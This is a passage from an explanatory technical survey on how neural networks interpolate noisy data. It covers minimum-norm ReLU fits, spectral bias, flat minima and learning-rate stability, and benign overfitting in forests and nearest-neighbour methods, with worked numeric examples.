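Joining the dots is always one of the cheapest exact fits, given a suitable choice of slopes beyond the outermost points. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, describes all the others, for a network with a free straight-line term:

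1. Join neighbouring points with straight lines and calculate each line's slope.
2. At every point except the first and last, record whether the slope rises, falls or stays the same from left to right. This is the sign of the estimated curvature.
3. If two neighbouring points have opposite signs, or either sign is zero, every minimum-norm fit is a straight line between them. The fit is also straight from the second point leftwards and from the second-last point rightwards.
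4. If the slope rises at both points, the fit can be any convex line (one that only bends upwards) on or below the straight line joining them. It must also stay above the extended lines from either side of the whole run of rising slopes, and remain convex along that run. If the slope falls at both points, the same rule applies upside down.

In the five-point example, the slope rises at 1, falls at 2 and rises at 3. Neighbouring changes in slope have opposite signs, so the tent is the only minimum-norm fit.

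Sometimes several curves fit the data with the same weight norm. For example, if the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, the lines joining neighbouring points have slopes −1, 0 and 1, so the slope rises at both 1 and 2. Between those two points, a network can draw a flat line, a parabola or a V without changing the norm.

| Shape between 1 and 2 | Value at 1.5 | Cost, constants free | Cost, constants penalised |
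|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0 | 2 | 3.65 |
| Parabola, (x − 1)(x − 2) | −0.25 | 2 | 3.62 |
| V with its point at 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3.61 |

All three have a steepest slope of 1. They tie because only the total change of slope matters, not how suddenly it happens. Savarese and colleagues saw this when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but fitted different curves.

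The last column includes the constants b in the penalty. A unit with a kink at x has b = −wx, so w² + b² equals w²(1 + x²), and each slope change adds √(1 + x²) times as much to the penalty as before. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) prove in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that the minimum-norm fit is then always unique, again with an unpenalised straight-line term. If the data never bend the same way over six or more consecutive points, this fit also has the fewest kinks of any exact fit. In the four-point example it is the V, with one kink. The penalties for the tent and the spike rise to about 9 and 179, and the tent is still the minimum.

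Boursier and Flammarion trained a 200-unit network with and without a penalty on its bias terms. With the penalty, the network's function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without it, the kinks were scattered and one stretch was almost a smooth curve. They say it's unclear whether fewer kinks help on new data. The penalty also makes the result depend on where zero lies on the input scale, because kinks farther from zero add more to it.

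### An error guarantee for correct labels

Hanin's rule implies that, for networks with one input, no minimum-norm fit is steeper than the steepest line joining two neighbouring points. Any function through the same points is at least that steep somewhere, so the fits with the smallest weights also have the smallest Lipschitz constant of all exact fits.

This bounds the error when the labels come without noise from a function with Lipschitz constant L and the m training inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Every new input is within 1/m of a training input, where the fit and the true function agree. Between that input and the new one, each function changes by at most L/m, so they differ by at most 2L/m. With L = 1 and 100 points, the error is at most 0.02. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because a function with Lipschitz constant L can be zero at every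 training input and still rise to L/(2m) in between.

The guarantee requires correct labels. One wrong label can make the joining lines much steeper than the true function, as it does in the five-point example, where the true function has L = 0.

The result also applies only if training reaches a minimum-norm fit. Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent does so when weight decay fades to zero during training, but leaves the question open. Hanin also cites a 2020 result that adding fresh random noise to the labels at each training step favours the same set of functions. However, Boursier and Flammarion point to regression problems in which gradient descent provably ends at a fit with the fewest kinks instead of the smallest weights. The next section covers the separate effect of the learning rate.

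### Several inputs

With two or more inputs, the kink of a hidden unit is a line, plane or hyperplane that runs across the whole input space. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, worked out which functions are cheap to build from such kinks. They use the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans. The transform Rf(w, b) adds up the values of f over the hyperplane that is perpendicular to the direction w and lies at distance b from the origin. Sliding the hyperplane along by changing b produces a function of one variable, and the cost depends on the high derivatives of that function. For an odd number of inputs d, and for f smooth enough and fading to zero far away,

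cost = γ ∫∫ |∂ᵈ⁺¹Rf(w, b)/∂bᵈ⁺¹| dw db, where γ = 1/(2(2π)ᵈ⁻¹)

Constant and linear terms again carry no penalty. When d = 1, each hyperplane is a single point and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|. Hanin builds on papers by Parhi and Nowak that also cover any number of inputs.

A network needs large weights to draw a spike, however many inputs it has. Making a bump n times narrower at the same height makes its weight penalty n times as large. For one bump with three inputs, Ongie and colleagues calculate a penalty of about 46 at a radius of 1, so the penalty is about 926 at a radius of 0.05. The Dirichlet energy, which is the total of the squared slopes and is what geometric complexity approximates, falls as this bump narrows. Narrowing it twentyfold makes the squared slopes 400 times as large but the volume 8,000 times as small, so the energy falls twentyfold. Minimising the Dirichlet energy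 over all functions would therefore lead to spikes at the data points, whereas minimising the weights does not.

Two features of the one-input case disappear, however, the first of which is joining the dots. With two inputs, the counterpart of the tent is a pyramid, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|). Its edges end at its base, whereas the kinks made by a single hidden layer go on forever. Ongie and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can't get arbitrarily close to the pyramid while its weights stay bounded, however many units it has. A network with two hidden layers produces the pyramid exactly with five units.

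When a network has many inputs, the function that needs the smallest weights can be much steeper than necessary. *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks* (2022) finds the radially symmetric function that needs the smallest weights to equal 1 at the centre of a ball of radius 1 and 0 everywhere outside the ball. Its Lipschitz constant, or maximum slope, grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs. A cone meets the same conditions with a slope of 1 in any dimension.

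### Low frequencies first

Minimum-norm results describe the function a network has at the end of training. During training, networks also tend to fit slow variations in the target before rapid ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a deep ReLU network on a sum of sine waves, and it learned the low frequencies first.

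A simplified network shows where the bias comes from. Suppose it has one input and its kinks are fixed, evenly spaced and very close together, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Each output weight sets the change of slope at one position, so integrating the output weights twice gives the function. Integrating a sine wave of frequency k twice divides it by k². Each step of gradient descent does this division twice, once when it converts the error into a change of weights and again when it converts that change into a change in the function. The error at frequency k therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to 1/k⁴, so a wave of twice the frequency takes sixteen times as long to learn.

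If training can also shift the kinks slightly, the factor of sixteen drops to about four for high frequencies. Shifting a kink adds a step to the function, which takes one integration instead of two. In both cases the network eventually learns the high frequencies, so spectral bias delays the fitting of an isolated wrong label but doesn't prevent it.

The simplified network also learns a different function. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights, and this fit minimises ∫(f″)² instead of ∫|f″|. Squaring penalises one large slope change more than the same total change spread over many small ones, so the curve has no kinks. If the straight-line part is not penalised, the curve is the natural cubic spline, a standard way of drawing a curve through points.

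This spline through the five points dips to about −0.165 on either side of the peak, and its steepest slope is 1.34. Its total slope change is 6.2, compared with 4 for the tent. The spline is steeper than the tent but looks smoother, which probably explains why Belkin and colleagues' 4,000 random ReLU units produced such a smooth-looking curve. Very wide networks that resemble kernel regression should behave similarly. Ongie and colleagues prove that no kernel method penalises functions in the same way as a ReLU network that trains both layers with small weights.

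### Smooth activation functions

Many current models, including language models such as GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*). One common choice, GELU, follows the ReLU's graph but rounds off the corner. A network of GELU units has derivatives everywhere, but it can still be arbitrarily steep, and a GELU unit with a large enough input weight bends almost as sharply as a ReLU.

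Weight decay does discourage such sharp bends. A GELU unit with input weight w spreads its bend over a width of about 1/w. To change the slope by a total of s, it needs an output weight of s/w, so its weight-decay penalty is ½(w² + s²/w²). This penalty is smallest at w = √|s|, where the bend is about 1/√|s| wide. A sharper bend has a larger penalty, whereas a ReLU's corner is perfectly sharp however its weights are scaled.

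Liu and colleagues study how well networks can approximate a target with s bounded derivatives. A ReLU network's function is made of straight pieces, and the error from fitting a straight piece to a curve is proportional to the square of the piece's length. With one input and one hidden layer, doubling the width therefore cuts the worst-case error by at most a factor of about four, however smooth the target is. They prove more generally that the worst-case error of a ReLU network with L layers of weights and width M can't fall faster than about M^(−2(L−1)) once s exceeds L − 1. With smooth activations, six layers are enough for the error to fall as M^(−2s) for every s. The ReLU limit at six layers is M^(−10), so the proven advantage of smooth activations applies only to targets with more than five bounded derivatives.

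They also prove that networks with smooth activations can learn from noisy examples at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. But the theorem assumes that the network has far fewer parameters than there are examples and that training finds the best fit available, so it doesn't apply to networks that interpolate. In a small experiment, they trained networks with one hidden layer on a smooth target. As the amount of data increased, error fell faster for tanh and GELU than for ReLU, though the smooth networks may just have been easier to train.

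### What changes with depth

The slope-change formula, Hanin's rule and the Radon formula all assume a single hidden layer. For deeper networks with one input, the evidence is mixed. In an example they call anecdotal, Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points, and each learned a function with the same minimum value under the slope-change formula.

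*Revealing the Structure of Deep Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) proves that connecting the points with straight lines is optimal at any depth, but only for an unusual architecture. The network sums the outputs of separate, parallel sub-networks and has adjustable constants (biases) only in the last hidden layer. The paper leaves standard deep networks as an open problem.

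Other architectures can place kinks elsewhere. *A Library of Mirrors* (2024) shows that training on one-dimensional data is equivalent to a Lasso problem, which selects a few functions from a fixed list by penalising the sizes of their coefficients. For some deeper networks, the list includes functions with kinks at mirror images of the training points. With several inputs, a second hidden layer can also reduce the weight norm needed to represent a function from infinite to small, as it does for the pyramid. We therefore can't use the single-layer formulas to predict what function a deep image classifier computes between photographs.

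## Does a flat minimum mean a smooth function?

Flat minima are another reason, besides small weights, that training might favour smooth functions. Flatness concerns changes to the weights and smoothness concerns changes to the input, but the two are connected because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, trained on squared error, a flat minimum implies a smooth function within the range of the data. With many inputs, or with the loss most classifiers use, a network can reach a very flat minimum and still have a steep function that copies the noise in its labels.

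### A factor that two gradients share

A network starts by multiplying its input x by the first layer's weight matrix W₁, so x and W₁ affect the output only through the product W₁x. Let u be the gradient of the output with respect to this product. By the chain rule,

gradient with respect to W₁ = u xᵀ

gradient with respect to x = W₁ᵀ u

The gradient with respect to W₁ has size ‖u‖ × ‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has size at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖u‖. Eliminating ‖u‖ gives

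‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖gradient with respect to W₁‖

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this inequality to connect flatness with smoothness. They measure flatness by the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights. When a network fits every example exactly and the loss is half the mean squared error, this trace equals the average squared size of the output's gradient with respect to all the weights. Therefore

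average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × trace of the Hessian

The left side is the geometric complexity of a network with one output.

We can check this on the small two-input network from earlier, relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂), which exactly fits the data points (1, −2) and (−2, 1) if their labels are −3 and 0. The trace is 7, with 2.5 from the first layer and 4.5 from the output weights. Since ‖W₁‖² is 2 and both inputs have a squared length of 5, the bound is 2.8, while the true average squared slope is 1. Counting only the first layer's share of the trace would give a bound of exactly 1, so the gap here comes entirely from curvature in the output weights.

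The bound is useful only if ‖W₁‖ stays small. Ma and Ying argue that training keeps it small, because gradient descent with a small learning rate nearly preserves the balance between neighbouring layers of a ReLU network. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the norm rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and had reached only 2.27 after 50,000. Across networks they trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, the typical weight gradient and input slope were strongly correlated, and both tended to be small when the learning rate was large and the batches were small.

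The bound also covers only the training inputs. Ma and Ying extend it by noting that moving an input x by a small step δ makes the same change to W₁x as keeping x fixed and adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁. If the weight gradient doesn't grow abruptly under such small changes to the weights, the function is also fairly smooth in a small ball around each training input. Their guarantee for new data requires almost all new inputs to fall inside these balls, which is plausible only if the data fill a low-dimensional set densely.

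Gamba and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, apply the same argument to the loss. For squared error, they show that the average squared slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most

(‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × 2 × (largest loss on any example) × (trace of the Hessian)

plus a term that vanishes faster than the loss. At an exact fit this no longer restricts the function, because the loss has zero slope at every training input however steep the function is. They also measured the trace in convolutional networks and ResNets of different widths. It peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell, as the slope of the loss did. But these networks used cross-entropy, so growing confidence may have flattened the loss in both the weights and the inputs.

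### The learning rate limits the curvature

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction in weight space is approximately λθ²/2, where θ is the displacement from the minimum and λ is the curvature. With learning rate η, a step of gradient descent changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ, so θ shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. In the two-input network, the curvature in the steepest direction is 7. With a learning rate of 0.2, each step multiplies θ by −0.4 and the weights settle. With a learning rate of 0.3, the factor is −1.1, so the weights overshoot by more each time and move away from the minimum.

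With many weights, the curvature in the steepest direction is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A minimum is stable for learning rate η if this eigenvalue is at most 2/η. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) show that stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches of the data, can settle only at stable minima. For gradient descent on the full data set, the condition is both necessary and sufficient for settling at a minimum.

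Curvature often ends up close to this limit. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how, in full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue rises to about 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. A larger learning rate therefore leads to a flatter minimum.

Combining this limit with the gradient inequality gives a very weak bound on slopes. If no eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, the trace is at most 2/η times the number of weights. For 1.5 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the bound allows a typical slope of about 5,500 even when ‖W₁‖ equals the length of the inputs. Gamba and colleagues point out that Ma and Ying's bound grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas the slopes they measured fell as networks grew past the interpolation threshold. A more useful result requires looking at each kink separately.

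### Kinks in the middle of the data

Mulayoff and colleagues study networks with one input and one hidden ReLU layer that fit their data exactly under squared error. They prove that every stable minimum satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

Without g(x), the left side would be the total change of slope, which small weights minimise. The weight g(x) depends only on the training inputs. It is the smaller of two numbers, one for each side of x. The number for the left side is

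P² × (average distance from x to the inputs on its left) × √(1 + m²)

where P is the share of training inputs to the left of x and m is their mean. The other number has the same form for the inputs on the right. The weight is largest near the middle of the data, shrinks towards the edges and is zero beyond them. The reason is that a hidden unit is on for the inputs on only one side of its kink. If few training inputs lie there, changing the unit's weights hardly affects the loss, so the unit can make a sharp bend without adding much curvature.

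The five-point example shows how strongly this favours gentle functions. The inputs are shifted to run from −2 to 2, with the wrong label at 0. The tent's half-width is just under 1 and each peak is slightly off centre, because the theorem doesn't apply when a kink falls exactly on a training input.

| Exact fit | Weighted change of slope | Learning rates at which it can't be stable |
|---|---|---|
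| Spike, half-width 0.05 | 34.0 | Above 0.029 |
| Tent | 1.15 | Above 0.60 |
| Lowest value for any exact fit | 1.04 | Above 0.65 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle on the spike, but the bound doesn't exclude the tent. At learning rates above 0.65, the bound excludes every exact fit with kinks away from the data points, so training couldn't fit every label exactly.

In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the learning rate. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function. In another experiment, a network trained with a large learning rate learned a function that was flat in the middle of the data but had relatively large changes of slope outside the data's range, where g(x) is zero.

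Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, extend the theorem to networks that don't fit their data exactly. They prove that when labels are noisy, an exact fit can be stable only if the learning rate is at most about 1/n², where n is the number of examples, however wide the network is. Roughly, the n² arises because neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so random noise in the labels makes the slope between them about n times the noise. In an exact fit, the slope has to change by that much at most of the n points, so the changes add up to about n². With 1,000 examples, the learning rate would have to be at most about one in a million, ignoring constants.

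Qiao and colleagues also prove that the generalisation gap of stable minima shrinks to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, at least away from the edges of the data. If the training error is also below the noise level, the error against the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, so ten times as much data cuts it by about 84 per cent. This is nearly the best possible rate for target functions with a limited total change of slope. The error of very wide networks that resemble kernel regression provably shrinks more slowly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a training error below the noise level, though it did in the experiments. As the learning rate was raised, test error first fell and then rose, because the function became too simple to follow the target.

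### Neural shattering

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove a similar bound for networks with several inputs. The weighted sum of the sizes of the hidden units' slope changes is at most 1/η − 1/2. Each unit's weight again depends on the squared share of training inputs on one side of its kink and on their average distance from the kink.

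The limit also affects which functions a network can learn. Given enough hidden units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Nacson and colleagues prove that this is no longer true if the approximations have to be stable at a fixed learning rate. They construct a function that stable networks with one hidden layer can't approximate closely, although a network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly at a stable minimum. Stable networks with one hidden layer can still approximate sufficiently smooth functions.

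In high dimensions, however, the bound permits very rough functions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, consider inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a unit's kink lies at distance t from the centre, the bound counts that unit in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2). For a kink at distance 0.9, this factor is 0.001 when d = 1 and 10⁻¹² when d = 10. A unit whose kink lies near the surface can therefore have very large weights without making the minimum unstable.

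With one input, few data points lie that close to the edge. But 65 per cent of the volume of a ten-dimensional ball is more than 0.9 of the radius from the centre, so most of the data are in the region where the bound hardly restricts the function. The ball's surface also has room for a huge number of separate caps, each of which a single unit can isolate. In the result, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering, each unit is on for only a few training points and uses large weights to fit them, including their noise.

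The generalisation gap of a stable minimum provably vanishes as the data grow, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of input variables. Halving the gap then takes at least 45 times as much data with ten input variables and about 10¹⁵ times as much with a hundred. For networks that minimise a weight-decay penalty, the gap shrinks at about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data.

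A worst-case result doesn't establish that gradient descent reaches such bad minima, but in Liang and colleagues' experiments it did. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, adding noise of variance 1 to the labels.

| Training | Share of the data for which a unit is on | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.9, no weight decay | At most 10% | About 1.105 |
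| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.1 | All units remain active | About 0.055 |

The paper calls these figures training errors, but they make sense only as errors against the noise-free function at the training inputs. A network that fits noise of variance 1 has an error of about 1 on that measure, even though its loss on the noisy labels is low. So without weight decay, the network fit nearly all the noise while at the edge of stability. The two runs also used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

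In further runs with one to five inputs, the error without weight decay shrank more slowly with added data when there were more inputs. With five inputs it fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so sixteen times as much data reduced it by only a quarter. With weight decay and a smaller learning rate, the same increase in data reduced it by at least three-quarters. Raising the learning rate alone didn't solve the problem. With five inputs, it increased the share of units that responded to only a few training points, and the weights of the units still active grew. With one input, a higher learning rate has almost the opposite effect and removes kinks.

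### Data on lines and data on a sphere

Real data rarely fill a ball evenly. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that the outcome depends on how easily hidden units can split the data into small groups.

Data on a sphere are the extreme case. A flat cut can separate any single point on a sphere from all the others, so a network can use one hidden unit for each training example. Changing that unit's weights affects the loss on only one of n examples, so the average loss hardly curves. Liang and colleagues prove that for any n distinct inputs on a sphere of radius 1 and any labels of size at most D, some network with at most n hidden units fits every label exactly, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at most

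1 + (D² + 2)/n

For 1,000 examples with labels of 1 and −1, this is 1.003, so the network is stable at learning rates up to about 1.99. The labels can be random. Rescaling every image in a data set to length 1 puts the images on a sphere, and the theorem then applies to them as long as no two coincide. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it.

Data on a few lines or planes are much harder to divide into small groups. If the inputs lie on several flat pieces of dimension m, the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)). The exponent depends on m, not on the number of input coordinates, because the part of a unit's weights perpendicular to a flat piece has no effect on the data there. For instance, each unit can make only one kink along a line, even when the inputs have many coordinates.

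Liang and colleagues compared the two cases in 50 dimensions, using the same training procedure and label noise of variance 1. With inputs on a sphere, the network soon fitted the noise, and its error against the true function was 1.02. With inputs on 20 lines, the error was 0.07. Most units in the first network were active on less than 10 per cent of the data, whereas many in the second were active on 10 to 40 per cent.

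This may be one reason ordinary networks do better than the result for a ball would suggest. Using 30,000 inputs and the same target function, Liang and colleagues found that gradient descent quickly fitted the noise when the inputs were random Gaussian vectors, but took orders of magnitude more steps to start overfitting on MNIST digits. The errors on MNIST were larger for digits near the outside of the data, which a single flat cut can separate from most of the rest.

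Even so, a low-dimensional data manifold is not enough by itself. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but a straight line can separate any data point on it from the others. The theorem assumes that the data lie on flat pieces, but the set on which photographs lie may bend through many dimensions. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Confidence can make a noisy fit look flat

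All of these guarantees assume squared error, whereas most classifiers use logistic loss or its version for several classes, cross-entropy. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove that flatness alone guarantees nothing under logistic loss, even with one input. They take n evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and give them any labels of 1 and −1. They then construct a network whose output is γ wherever the label is 1 and −γ wherever it is −1, with nearly straight lines in between. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most

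(n²γ + 1) e^(−γ)

up to a constant factor. As γ grows, the loss becomes as flat as one likes, but the function becomes steeper. The table shows this for 100 examples, leaving out the constant.

| Output size γ | Slope between neighbours with different labels | Curvature bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 495 | 337 |
| 10 | 990 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.0004 |

As a network becomes more confident in its predictions, its loss becomes flatter with respect to the weights, as it does with respect to the inputs. This can't happen under squared error, because the outputs have to match the labels, not just have the right sign.

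Flatness still helps where the network is unsure. Qiao and Wang prove that the slope of a flat solution can change only by a limited amount between its leftmost and rightmost uncertain predictions. If its error also approaches the best possible as data accumulate, it learns the target at a nearly optimal rate there. They also bound the generalisation gap for networks with limited weights, a restriction that excludes the overconfident solutions. As in the high-dimensional case, limiting the weights gives a guarantee that flatness doesn't. Qiao and Wang don't show that gradient descent reaches the flat, noisy fits they construct.

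### The dispute over flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s, before these theorems, that flat minima generalise better. They reasoned that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so the network has a shorter description. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that large-batch training tends to end at minima with high parameter sharpness and worse test accuracy, while small batches lead to flatter ones.

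Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. SAM often improves image classifiers, but researchers have since questioned whether flatness is the reason. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Wen and colleagues which argues that SAM doesn't necessarily find flatter minima.

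In 2017 Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic objection that rescaling ReLU units changes flatness but not the function. If we multiply the weights into the two-input network's hidden units by 10 and divide the output weights by 10, the trace of the Hessian rises from 7 to about 450, and the highest learning rate at which the minimum is stable falls from 0.29 to 0.004. A network can therefore generalise well at a minimum with very high parameter sharpness.

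The objection is weaker in the other direction, because no rescaling of the hidden units in this example brings the trace below about 6.7. Reducing the curvature in one layer raises it in the other. Qiao and Wang point out that Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp minima can generalise, which leaves open whether flat minima can fail to generalise. The theorems on stable minima avoid the problem because they require only that at least one set of weights representing the function is flat enough. The examples on a sphere and under logistic loss are therefore stronger evidence than rescaling against the idea that flatness ensures generalisation, because in both a network that has memorised random labels really is flat.

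Other researchers responded to Dinh and colleagues with measures that rescaling doesn't affect. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies the curvature with respect to the last layer's weights by the sum of the squares of those weights. In the two-input network, the sum is 2 and the curvature is 4.5, which gives 9. After the rescaling, they are 0.02 and 450, and the product is still 9. Rescaling doesn't affect the Fisher–Rao norm either, because it multiplies each weight by the loss gradient with respect to that weight. Petzka and colleagues found that relative flatness was among the measures most strongly correlated with a small generalisation gap.

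Mason-Williams and colleagues used both measures to compare ordinary training with training that added weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. They trained ResNets, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, starting the compared networks from the same random seeds. The regularised networks often ended at minima with higher parameter sharpness, yet they generalised better. They also tended to have more accurate confidence estimates and to be more robust to corrupted images. Flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one training method can therefore disappear or reverse across methods.

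Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the higher parameter sharpness to the complexity of the learned function. In small two-class problems, they moved the classes closer together, which forced the network to learn a tighter decision boundary. Parameter sharpness rose even when the network classified all new points correctly.

Confidence may also be part of the explanation. Both invariant measures approach zero as a classifier's predicted probabilities for the training labels approach one, because the gradients and the curvature of the loss vanish. An unregularised network can reach a very low training loss and so appear flat, while weight decay and augmentation usually keep the loss higher. If so, the measures partly reflect how closely a network has fitted its training data, and a low value is weak evidence that the function is smooth.

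Research on grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later, has produced conflicting results. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe experiments by Han and colleagues (2025) in which preventing relative flatness from improving during training stopped networks from moving beyond memorisation. But *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs two-layer ReLU networks in which memorising and generalising solutions have exactly the same trace, although the generalising solutions have smaller weights. There, a memorising solution can be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, so SAM may leave it sooner. Flatness can then speed up the move to a generalising solution without determining which solution generalises.

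## Can a network fit wrong labels without harm?

In theory it can, if the function is wrong only in a tiny region around each mislabelled point, so that hardly any new inputs fall there. Random forests come close to this on some data, and Haas and colleagues have designed a kernel and a network to do it. Fitting wrong labels does seem to harm ordinary image classifiers. Their error on new images increases by roughly the share of training labels that were wrong.

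A network can fit a wrong label with a spike or a tent, as in the five-point example. The spike leaves the smooth background intact, whereas the tent gives the wrong answer over a wide region around the mislabelled point. The harm from either depends on how many new inputs fall where it gives the wrong answer.

### The cost of 20 per cent wrong labels

Suppose every input belongs to exactly one of two classes, and an experimenter flips 20 per cent of the training labels at random. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. With enough data, that example almost always has the same true class as the new input, but its label is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the rule gets 20 per cent of new inputs wrong. More data doesn't help, because doubling the number of examples halves the size of the region around each wrong label but doubles the number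 of such regions. If the test labels are equally noisy, a classical formula puts the rule's error at 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, whereas a predictor that always gave the true class would have an error of 20 per cent. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) uses this formula as a benchmark.

Narrow spikes can cause far less error than the nearest-neighbour rule. If 20 per cent of n training labels are wrong, and the spike at each one covers a share v of the input space, the total error is 0.2nv. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, v is about 1/n, so the error is about 20 per cent however large n is. If v is 1/n² instead, the error is 0.2/n, which is 0.02 per cent for 1,000 examples and approaches zero as n grows.

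### Boosting and random forests

A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into boxes with a series of yes-or-no tests. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data and keeps dividing until every box contains a single class. A resample includes any given example about 63 per cent of the time, so most trees reproduce its label, even if it is wrong. But the box around a wrong label is often a thin strip, and its shape differs from tree to tree. The forest predicts the class chosen by the most trees, so it gives the wrong label only where most of the strips overlap, very close to the mislabelled point.

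Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, call such a fit "spiked-smooth". They argue that AdaBoost works in the same way. It adds trees one at a time, giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. When they split a run of 1,000 trees into ten blocks of 100, each block fitted every training label on its own, so the full run was an average of ten exact fits.

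Wyner and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour rule, AdaBoost and random forests on data in which every point had the same true class but 20 per cent of the labels were flipped. With two inputs and 400 examples, the nearest-neighbour rule misclassified 21 per cent of the input square, AdaBoost 13 per cent and a random forest 6 per cent. With 20 inputs and 5,000 examples, AdaBoost misclassified 8 of 10,000 new points and the forest misclassified one. The second test is easier than it looks, because two random points in a 20-dimensional cube are typically about 1.8 apart, so few test points fall near a wrong label. They therefore also tested points only 0.1 away from each mislabelled example. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassified all of these points, while AdaBoost's error on them kept falling as it added trees.

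Any method that averages has an advantage when the true class is the same everywhere, but such methods also did better on real data. Wyner and colleagues flipped 100 training labels, about 2.6 per cent of the training set, in a dataset of spoken vowel recordings. Test error rose by 2.1 percentage points for the nearest-neighbour rule, 1.2 for AdaBoost and 0.6 for the random forest. The increase for the nearest-neighbour rule is a little below 2.6 points because flipping a label sometimes corrects a wrong prediction.

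Preventing the trees from fitting the noise didn't help in another of their experiments, which had five inputs. AdaBoost with trees that split only once left some training labels unfitted and disagreed with the best possible rule on 141 of 1,000 new points. With deep trees, it fitted every training label and disagreed on 116.

### Why many inputs help

Averaging over neighbours can also produce spikes directly. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, predict a label from the k nearest training examples, giving an example at distance r the weight

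r^(−δ)

The weight becomes infinite at distance zero, so the prediction matches every training label exactly. A little further away, the other neighbours together outweigh the nearest one. Suppose a wrong label lies at distance r from a new input and 100 other neighbours all lie at about distance R, with 80 of their labels right and 20 wrong. The nearby wrong label decides the prediction only if r^(−δ) is more than 60 times R^(−δ). In d dimensions, the region where this happens fills a share 60^(−d/δ) of the ball of radius R around the wrongly labelled point. Belkin and colleagues' theorem requires δ to be less than d/2, so the share is below 1 in 3,600, and using more neighbours reduces it further. If k grows at the right rate as data accumulate, the method's squared error shrinks as fast as that of the best methods that don't fit the noise.

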